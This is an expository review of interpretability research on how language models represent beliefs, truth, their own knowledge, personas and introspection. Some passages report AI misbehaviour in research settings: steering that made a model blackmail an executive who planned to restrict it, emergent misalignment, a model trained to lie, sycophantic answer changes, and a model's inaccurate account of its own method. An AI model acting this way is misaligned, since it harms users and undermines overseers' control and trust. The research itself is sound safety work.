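A regression with 64 inputs has some freedom to produce the expected shape even if the network doesn't represent it, so the researchers tested for this. The pattern still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The pattern also emerged gradually during training, so it was not a product of the network's design.

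The activations held more information than the model needed to predict the next symbol. In a second source, different beliefs can lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between the beliefs (*R*² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (0.31). The researchers had to combine all the layers to see this, because the last layer can discard distinctions that don't affect the next symbol. Their evidence comes from regression, so it is stronger evidence that the beliefs and their structure can be decoded from the activations than that the model uses them.

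*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that recurrent networks, an older design, develop the same geometry, and explains attention as a way of moving information within the triangle. It is much less clear whether large models do this with ordinary text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes later work in which a transformer learned several hidden variables at once and kept its belief about each in a separate, nearly perpendicular subspace. But it points out that these models, too, learned only from artificial symbols, and proposes tests that hide a variable with a known structure in natural-looking text. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that base models encode their predictions along curved surfaces, though only in tasks with numbers. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)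 developed a way to search large models for such shapes, and leaves open whether they exist for hidden variables such as a word's grammatical role.

Gupta and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and varied how strongly the wording favoured each day. The activations stayed close to the direction of one day or the other, and moved 21 to 27% closer to the centre of the circle as the split became more even. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the idea, in which the model has a corner for each weekday and stores beliefs as points between them, because an even split between Monday and Tuesday should then lie halfway between their corners. The result isn't decisive, since such sentences describe how often something happens on each day, and a reader can be quite certain about that.

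## What a model takes to be true and whether it knows an answer

A model can be uncertain about the world, such as when a flight leaves, and also about itself. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia. The model may represent the statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true, which is a representation of the world. It may also estimate an 80% chance that its answer is right, which is confidence. Before it settles on an answer, it may also represent that it has the relevant knowledge. Only the last two are about the model, so only they would belong to a self-model.

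### Looking for truth without labels

A probe trained on statements that people have labelled true or false may learn the labellers' mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this with contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels. The method takes a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and runs the model on two versions, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". It subtracts the average activation for each kind of answer, to remove the effect of the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. A linear probe then turns the two activations into *p*₊ and *p*₋, the probabilities that the "Yes" version and the "No" version are true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

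(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises hedging, because it is the square of the smaller probability. If *p*₊ is 0.9 and *p*₋ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. But models behaved much the same when the answers in the prompt were correct, so the drop may have been caused by the unusual prompt rather than the falsehoods in it.

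Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, even one unrelated to truth. For example, let *h* be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and suppose the probe outputs *p*₊ = *h* and *p*₋ = 1 − *h*. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe; that depends on which features are most prominent in the activations.

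Their experiments used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of the probes detected the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion. The activations still carried information about the review itself, but nothing in the method favoured it over Alice's opinion.

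### Making a false statement look true

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) returned to using labelled statements, but only simple, uncontroversial ones, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". Activation patching in Llama 2 showed that the information affecting whether the model classified a statement as true or false was concentrated at the end of the statement, including at the full stop. They subtracted the mean activation for false statements at that point from the mean for true ones, and used the result as the truth direction, θ.

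For the causal test, the model had to label statements about Spanish vocabulary "TRUE" or "FALSE". The researchers added θ to the activations at the end of each false statement and measured

effect = (*D*ₐ − *D*₋) / (*D*₊ − *D*₋),

where *D* is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE": *D*₊ for true statements, *D*₋ for false ones, and *D*ₐ for false ones after the edit. If *D*₊ is 0.8, *D*₋ is −0.6 and *D*ₐ is 0.5, the effect is 1.1 / 1.4, or 0.79. An effect of 1 means that the model accepts false statements as readily as true ones.

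In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding a direction computed from statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85 on false statements. Subtracting it from true statements had the opposite effect, with a size of 0.97. An ordinary linear probe trained on the same statements classified the Spanish statements about as well, but its direction had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52. The first direction is not specific to one topic, since it was computed from statements about geography and also worked on statements about vocabulary.

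An apparent representation of truth might only represent how likely the text is, since "Paris is in France" is both true and common. Negation separates the two. "Paris is not in France" is false, but "France" is still the most likely word after "Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark found that truth and probability correlated at 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance at identifying true statements when truth and likelihood conflicted, so the model encodes more than likelihood.

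The causal test separates truth from likelihood less clearly. A difference of means between likely and unlikely text, with no facts involved, also had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. Truth and likelihood are strongly correlated (0.95) in the Spanish statements, so editing either could have produced the result. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that researchers cannot use uncontroversial statements to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". For that, researchers would need popular misconceptions that the model has the knowledge to reject.

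### Negation, counting and flattery

Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that some early truth probes failed on sentences containing "not". In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi traced this problem to the choice of layer. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards scores 0.

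In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" scored close to 0 on negated ones. A probe that detected whether the city and country belong together would score this way. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise proposes that success on negation depends more on the model than on the probe.

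Other failures are harder to fix by changing layers. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, where a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Even putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original. The models tested had at most 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

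A model may have a general truth direction even if a probe fails on new material. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and specialised directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of both. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They almost entirely failed to detect flattery, in which the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A single probe trained on all these kinds of material did well on every one.

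Post-training seems to make the flattery problem worse. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on flattery in the base model and 0.62 in the assistant version. Ying and colleagues also found that steering along specialised directions made correct answers more likely relative to wrong ones, while steering along the general direction slightly harmed performance. The model may therefore make little use of the general direction, even though an observer can read it.

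### Whose belief a probe reads

A probe trained only on cases where the model tells the truth is ambiguous in another way, which *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrated with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. The true bit and the required answer always match in conversations with allies and always differ in conversations with rivals, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could be reading either.

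Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, until it lied to every rival. At the last layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which means its readings were almost perfectly reversed. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The bit the model lied about was therefore still there, and the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. But the prompt states that bit, so the second probe may only have found a copy of the input, and its score doesn't show what the model believes.

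Role-play raises a similar question, since a model playing Charles Darwin will endorse ideas now known to be false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) placed probe readings on a scale from 0, the average for false statements, to 1, the average for true ones. Training Llama 3.3 70B on answers in the voice of a historical figure raised that figure's false beliefs by only 0.05. The probe could register larger changes, since falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28 in a model that had become broadly malicious after training on narrow harmful data.

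The probe's readings did not always match behaviour. After more thorough character training, the model defended a figure's false beliefs 62% of the time when challenged, slightly more often than the malicious model defended its falsehoods (56%), but the readings rose by only 0.12. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that the probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) avoids this difficulty by defining a model's "default belief" as what the Assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. This is practical, but it ties belief to what one character says, so a probe has to be checked against that character's answers.

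### Calibration

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and another 100 with 60% confidence. It is calibrated if it gets 90 of the first group and 60 of the second right. If it gets only 70 of the first group right, its average calibration error is

½ × |0.9 − 0.7| + ½ × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.10.

A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell which answers it knows. A model that gave every answer 75% confidence would be perfectly calibrated if 75% of them were right, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to trust.

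*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022), the best-known early study, found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The models could also propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. Separately, the researchers trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer correctly, called P(IK) for "I know". These predictions partly carried over to new kinds of question, but with worse calibration. The predicted probability also rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a hint, so the models were not judging only how obscure the question sounded.

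Conversation complicates confidence because a user may challenge the answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a truth probe on the model's first answers, froze it, and took further readings after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the readings tracked the answer the model kept. A high reading may therefore partly reflect commitment to an answer, so a monitor that treats it as a measure of evidence could be wrong.

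A model's output probabilities also depend on components that have little to do with any particular fact. *Confidence regulation neurons in language models* describes neurons that raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This moves the model's prediction towards or away from one based only on token frequencies.

### Known and unknown names

Models often invent facts about people and things they have no information about. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features that help determine whether this happens. They asked Gemma 2 base models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active at the last token of each name,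 and gave each feature a score:

score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it.

To find features that detect unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. They chose the features with the highest minimum score across the four types, so a feature specific to basketball would not qualify. The best ones were in the middle layers. One feature was active for LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", and another for the invented player Wilson Brown and the invented song "Turquoise Submarine".

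The researchers then steered the assistant version of the 2-billion-parameter model while asking it 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer almost every time. It also made the model decline a question about a famous player. Preventing the model from writing to that feature's direction made it decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature had a smaller effect, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss.

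These edits were strong, since the added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, but the researchers compared them with random features at the same strength. The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, which suggests that post-training attached refusal to existing features.

The features affect how the model retrieves facts as well as whether it answers. Certain attention heads move information from a name to the end of the prompt, and they attend less to unknown names. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to a known name.

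### A refusal that is on by default

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to find a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When someone asks the Assistant a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress that group and allow the model to respond. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replies that it cannot tell when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person.

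The researchers tested this by activating the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin. The model then consistently claimed that he played chess.

The same error can occur without any intervention, because the circuit responds to the name and the question may concern something else:

| Question | Name recognised? | Fact available? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | yes | yes | correct answer |
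| Michael Batkin's sport | no | no | declines |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | yes | apparently not | names a paper he didn't write |

Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, so his name switches off the default refusal. The model still has to name a paper, and if it can't recall the right one, it gives a famous paper from his field. The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* gives another example of recognition without accurate knowledge. In Arabic, Gemma confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, but steering the recognition features still worked.

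### Knowledge or familiarity

Lindsey and colleagues describe such circuits as primitive "metacognitive" circuits that let the model know the extent of its knowledge. A more modest reading is that the circuits detect familiar names. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites research from 1997 showing that people's apparent insight into their own memories can similarly come from cues such as familiarity, without access to the memories themselves.

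The Karpathy case favours interpreting the feature as a signal of familiarity. The feature was wrong about Karpathy if it means "I know the answer", but right if it means "this name is familiar". Under the second interpretation, the mistake came later, when the model answered because the name was familiar. This interpretation also predicts that such mistakes should occur when obscure questions are asked about famous names.

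Another feature that Ferrando and colleagues found is similarly ambiguous. Its activation before an assistant version of Gemma answered predicted whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.73. But the feature also responded to news reports in which the cause of a fire was still under investigation or a patient's condition had not been disclosed. It seems to represent that something is unknown, whether to the model or to people described in the text.

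Even so, familiarity with a name can be part of a self-model, because it depends on the model's own training and the model uses it to decide whether to answer. The evidence doesn't show that the model checks whether it has the particular fact it needs. Researchers could test this by training a model on text that mentions one invented person thousands of times without giving a birthplace, and another only a few times but always with one. When the model is asked where each person was born, the "known answer" features should activate more strongly for the second person if they track knowledge, and for the first if they track familiarity.

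## How models represent the Assistant and other speakers

Whether a name is familiar is one thing a model can represent about itself. Another is which character it is playing.

### From predicting characters to playing one

Knowing who is speaking and what they want makes it easier to predict what comes next in a text. Karvonen's chess models estimated the players' skill for this reason, and ordinary text has far more kinds of speaker. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. To do this, it had to take account of David's ambition and Linda's ignorance of it.

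A base model can act as a crude assistant by continuing a transcript in which a user asks questions and an "Assistant" gives good answers. Post-training makes the Assistant's lines more helpful and accurate, and chat software puts every user's message into the same transcript format. Outside that format, the Assistant may not appear. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the bare text "Please write me a poem about cats", it continued as if the sentence were part of a computer file instead of writing a poem.

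Marks and colleagues propose that post-training mostly selects and refines one of the many characters the base model can already play. This would explain some odd slips. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as a human author would.

### The user's traits

The Assistant's lines also depend on who it is talking to. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) looked for a representation of the user in Llama 2 Chat 13B. Language models played users of a given age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status, and linear probes learned to tell these users apart from the chat model's activations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later compared the probes with a classifier that saw only the words of the conversations:

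| Trait | Accuracy of probe | Accuracy from wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 |

A probe could reach these scores just by detecting vocabulary, so they are weak evidence that the model has inferred an age. This doesn't rule out that the model represents the user, since any reader would have to infer a stranger's age from their words.

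Steering is a better test because the user's words stay the same. The dashboard has a second set of probes for steering, which lets users change how the model represents them and see how its answers change. These probes were less accurate than the wording classifier for all four traits, but a direction can be useful for steering even if it isn't the most accurate way to detect a trait.

### Emotions attributed to speakers

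There is stronger evidence that models use representations of speakers' emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

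The resulting vectors' activations depend on what a situation means. In one test, a user cheerfully reported taking a painkiller and feeling great. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raised the "terrified" vector's activation in later layers, although the user expressed no fear. The activations also indicate how the Assistant is about to respond. Activations at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, correlated at 0.87 with those during the reply, compared with 0.59 for activations at the end of the user's message.

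Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model represents the current speaker's emotion in one set of directions and the other person's emotion in another, nearly perpendicular set. It uses the same two sets whether the speaker is the user, the Assistant or an invented "Person 1", so they found no representation specific to the Assistant's emotions. They also found no convincing sign of an emotional state that stays active throughout a conversation. The model may instead retrieve a speaker's emotion from earlier tokens when it is relevant, much as it retrieves the contents of a cup.

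To test whether the vectors affect choices, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo rating, as if the activities were chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity's description raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average. Under the Elo formula, two equally attractive activities would then no longer be tied, and the model would choose the steered one

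1 / (1 + 10^(−212/400)) = 77%

of the time. The "hostile" vector lowered ratings by 303 points.

Emotion vectors also affected decisions about blackmail in a test scenario where an AI system learns that the executive who is about to restrict it is having an affair. Adding the "desperate" vector made an early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmail the executive more often, and adding "calm" made it do so less often. Subtracting "calm" at high strength often led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company instead. These results do not imply that the model feels anything.

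### Persona vectors

Emotions pass, but a character's traits should persist. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. To extract one, researchers write pairs of opposing instructions, for example telling the model to be malicious in one and kind in the other. The model answers the same questions under both, and the researchers average its activations over the answers:

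*v* = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it).

This is a difference of means, so it may partly reflect the tone of the answers.

A persona vector can reveal what further training, or fine-tuning, has done to a model. Researchers run the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and calculate

shift = (average activation after − average activation before) · *v* / ‖*v*‖.

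A positive shift along the "evil" vector suggests that training has made the model more malicious, even if the training data seemed to be about something else. Marks and colleagues stress that the same vectors respond to instructions, examples in a conversation and fine-tuning. The "evil" vector can also be broken down into sparse autoencoder features for manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which are all active on ordinary text about those topics.

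### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. A model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

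To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's sparse autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activation had increased, steered with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misbehaviour. The strongest, a "toxic persona" feature, caused misbehaviour when added to the original GPT-4o and suppressed it when subtracted from the fine-tuned models. In ordinary text, this feature is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm.

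These features suggest how narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious or sarcastic speaker, so strengthening the feature for such a speaker helps the model predict its training data, but also brings out that character's other habits. Writing insecure code on request doesn't suggest a malicious character, so the explanation also fits a result that Marks and colleagues discuss, in which training on insecure code no longer causes broad misbehaviour if the user in the training examples explicitly asks for that code to be insecure.

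The toxic persona feature may be useful as an early warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on the test for misbehaviour. Misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The feature also separated every misaligned model from every normal one, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had selected the feature using many of the same models. Training on only about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misbehaviour caused by insecure code.

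In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. The training also weakened features linked to the Assistant's identity in these models. They traced the harmful features to web documents about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably cause misbehaviour, but training on questions and answers with the same content did. This makes sense if the model has to learn something about the Assistant in particular, since a story about a villain is little evidence of how the Assistant behaves.

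*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also damages the model's ability to play different characters. When a model trained on insecure code played a range of personas, its activations varied in fewer directions than the original model's. This general loss of variety could occur alongside a shift towards a darker character.

### The Assistant Axis

Persona vectors describe single traits. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They collected 275 characters, including a lawyer, a jester and a ghost. They wrote five sets of instructions for each character and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per character. They used another model to filter out responses that were out of character, then averaged the activations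 over the rest.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction was very similar in all three models. Characters such as evaluators and consultants were at one end and fantastical ones such as bards and ghosts at the other, with the default Assistant close to the first extreme. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly as

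*a* = (average activation as the Assistant) − (average activation across the other characters).

Steering the models away from the Assistant along this axis made them identify more fully with their roles. When Qwen was asked where it came from while playing an economist, it normally named the company that developed it, but when steered, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

Post-training seems to build the axis from something already present in base models. Lu and colleagues took the axis from post-trained models and used it to steer the corresponding base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". With steering, the completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose.

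The researchers had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects to see which conversations move a model along the axis. The tested models stayed near the Assistant when helping with code or writing but moved away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, especially when users revealed emotional distress or pressed the model to describe its own experience. The latest user message predicted where the next response would fall (*R*² of 0.53 to 0.77) but not how far it would move from the previous one (0.10). Apparent drift may therefore mostly reflect gradual changes in what the user writes. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker of illegal trading tips, and a series of practical questions brought it back into the Assistant's range.

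Distance from the Assistant was moderately correlated with harmful answers to later questions (0.39 to 0.52). The character also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

Lu and colleagues then limited how far the activations could move, a method they call activation capping. If *a* has length one and τ is the chosen limit, the rule is

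*h* becomes *h* + (τ − *h* · *a*)*a* when *h* · *a* is below τ, and otherwise stays the same.

With a limit of 10, for example, a reading of 7 rises to 10 and a reading of 12 stays at 12. They applied this to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to get around the models' safeguards, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In a simulated conversation, the original Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

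This is good evidence that the axis affects behaviour. The 60% figure may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best of many settings using the same kinds of test. They also didn't test models trained to reason at length, or the most capable models.

### What role-played characters share with the Assistant

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study whether a role-played character replaces the Assistant or is built on top of it, which a position on one axis can't show. They tested a small model, Gemma 3 4B, in three settings. The model answered emotional messages as itself, answered them as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog named Poppy), or wrote stories about other characters.

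The role-played characters kept many of the Assistant's features. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of responses for the Assistant and all four characters. A feature for being a language model named Gemma was active in 11 to 68% of responses, depending on the character. With one exception, features for the Assistant's traits and identity were almost absent from the stories. Later layers added material specific to each character, such as sensory detail for Poppy.

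Part of this shared core may come from the task. The Assistant and the role-played characters were all replying to an emotional user, while the story characters were not replying to anyone, so a feature for validating the user's emotions would naturally appear only in the first two settings. The feature for being Gemma is harder to explain this way. The main findings also held in Llama 3.1 8B.

Danilov and colleagues also found two features that help switch the model from a detached voice to an immersed one. One was active in nearly all stories and at least 90% of responses for each role-played character, but in only 8% of ordinary Assistant responses. The other was sometimes active in Assistant responses too, most often when users expressed stress (23%) or anger (16%). Some of these responses became theatrical, which may be a small-scale version of the drift that Lu and colleagues observed.

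### Judging "I wrote this"

If a model represents the Assistant as itself, it might recognise the Assistant's writing as its own. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, showed the model single texts and asked whether it had written them. The post-trained model distinguished its own writing from people's in three of four sets of texts, with only 57 to 66% accuracy. The base model was at chance on all four. In a separate test with pairs of texts, the post-trained model could also tell its own writing from that of other AI models, but mostly not when the texts were cut to the same length.

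The researchers then subtracted the model's average activations for human texts from those for its own texts, using cases it had judged correctly. Adding this vector at layer 16 made the model claim it had written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. With the vector removed, the model claimed under 30% of texts instead of about half, whether or not it had written them. Adding the vector only to the text being judged also made the model treat that text as its own.

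The vector seems to respond to style at least as much as to authorship. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or technical. A model that had learned to represent itself as the kind of speaker who writes cheerfully would behave in much the same way.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) extended the test to other characters. Llama 3.1 70B wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles as 22 characters. Then, playing each of those characters and also as the plain Assistant, it judged whether it had written each summary. As the Assistant, it claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of 0.05. The judgements were not symmetrical: the probability of claiming the dragon's summaries as the pirate was 0.97, but the probability of claiming the pirate's as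 the dragon was 0.30.

The obvious explanation is that a character claims a text if it finds the text about as predictable as the true author would. This failed for distinctive characters such as the pirate. A better predictor was

advantage = *H*(Assistant) − *H*(character),

where *H* is the model's average uncertainty about the next token while reading the text in that role. Suppose *H* is 2.5 for the Assistant and 1.5 for the dragon. The advantage is 1, which makes the dragon more likely to claim the text, whoever wrote it.

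G. tried replacing the Assistant in this formula with each of the 22 characters. For seven of the eight most distinctive judges, the Assistant was among the three best of the 23 references. It was a poor reference for characters that resemble it, such as the librarian. G. suggests that the model compares two hypotheses, "this character wrote it" and "the Assistant wrote it", but the evidence is correlational and the mechanism is unknown.

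### A self-model or one character among many

Much of the evidence favours treating the Assistant as one character among many. The model represents the Assistant's emotions in the same way as anyone else's, and the axis on which the Assistant lies has a counterpart in base models. Fine-tuning can also change the Assistant's personality by strengthening features for fictional villains.

Post-training still gives the Assistant a special role among the characters a model plays. Other characters keep some of the Assistant's features, and a model playing a distinctive character uses the Assistant as a reference when judging who wrote a text. In concept injection tests, where researchers add a concept to a model's activations and check whether the model notices it, models also do best when playing the Assistant.

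The Assistant's preferences can affect even the text of a user's message. Marks and colleagues describe a prompt in which the user gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless probability problem if a coin lands heads and asks for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The user's message breaks off just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, and the preference for the more pleasant task held across many versions of the prompt. The base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances. If the Assistant were only a character, its preferences should not affect a coin flip in the user's message.

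A self-model includes information about which character the model is playing, so the Assistant Axis is part of one. But a description of the Assistant can be wrong about the network that produces it, as when Claude wrote about "our bodies". The familiarity signals for names depend on the network's own training. Self-recognition involves both the character and the network's training. The model learned the Assistant's style by being trained to produce it, but it can mistake text from another AI model with a similar style for its own.

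## Whether models can report their own internal states

A model's account of its own computation can be wrong even when its answer is right. In a 2025 study, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it incorrectly said it had used the standard school method, adding the ones to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

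The attribution graph showed a different method. One path used the rough sizes of the two numbers to estimate a sum near 92. A parallel path used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations and learned to add by predicting correct sums, so its training didn't require its explanations to match its method.

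### What counts as introspection

A correct explanation would not have proved much either, because the model could have picked it up from its training text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published online in October 2025, therefore sets four requirements for an introspective report:

- Accuracy: the report is true.
- Grounding: the report depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
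- Internality: the state affects the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in that state before it reports it.

The model's account of addition does not meet the accuracy requirement. A model's statement that it is a transformer is accurate, but the model may only be repeating text it learned in training. The last requirement is the hardest to test. If researchers steer a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may write "I am thinking about" and then "love" simply because the steering made that word likely.

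Other researchers focus on privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as having strict privileged access to a quantity if its internal states encode the quantity and an observer who sees only its input and output text cannot reliably work it out. This distinction matters for interpreting an apparent success by Comsa and Shanahan, who found that a model could identify its own sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. Song and colleagues then showed that the model was judging the style of its text. After writing a "crazy" sentence, it usually reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting, and a different model reading the same text did just as well.

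Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in a test by Ji-An and colleagues. In that test, researchers label sentences by where the model's activations fall along some direction, show the model examples, and ask it to label new sentences. Models can do this, but so can a linear probe that sees only the vectors for the input words, before any layer has processed them. When Singh and colleagues used a direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label.

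### Predicting their own behaviour

If a model has privileged access to itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Binder and colleagues tested this in 2024. They trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, and trained other models on records of the first models' behaviour. Each of the first models predicted its own behaviour better than the model trained on its records did.

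Song and colleagues later offered a simpler explanation. The more similar two models are, the better one predicts the other, and a model is most similar to itself. After accounting for similarity, they found no further advantage for self-prediction. A model could also work out the answer it would give and identify the required property from that answer, without representing its own processing.

Plunkett and colleagues ran a better-controlled test in 2025. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose between pairs of items, such as flats or refrigerators, on behalf of 100 fictional people. Each person gave random weights to five attributes, and these weights never appeared in the training data. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove the models' choices, compared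 with 0.10 and −0.01 for models that had not learned those preferences. Training on accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 for new kinds of choice.

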